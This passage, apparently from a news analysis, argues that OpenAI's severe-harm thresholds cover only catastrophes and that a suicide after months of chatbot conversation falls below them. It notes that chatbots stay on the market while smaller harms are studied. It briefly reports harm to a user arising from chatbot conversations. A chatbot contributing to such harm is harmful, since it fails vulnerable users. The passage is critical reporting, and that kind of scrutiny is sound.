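But these thresholds cover only possible catastrophes. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot falls far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The company says it has other safeguards for smaller harms, and Fortune reports that OpenAI now deals with political campaigning through its terms of service. While researchers try to establish whether a chatbot causes these smaller harms, it usually stays on the market and any harm to its users continues.
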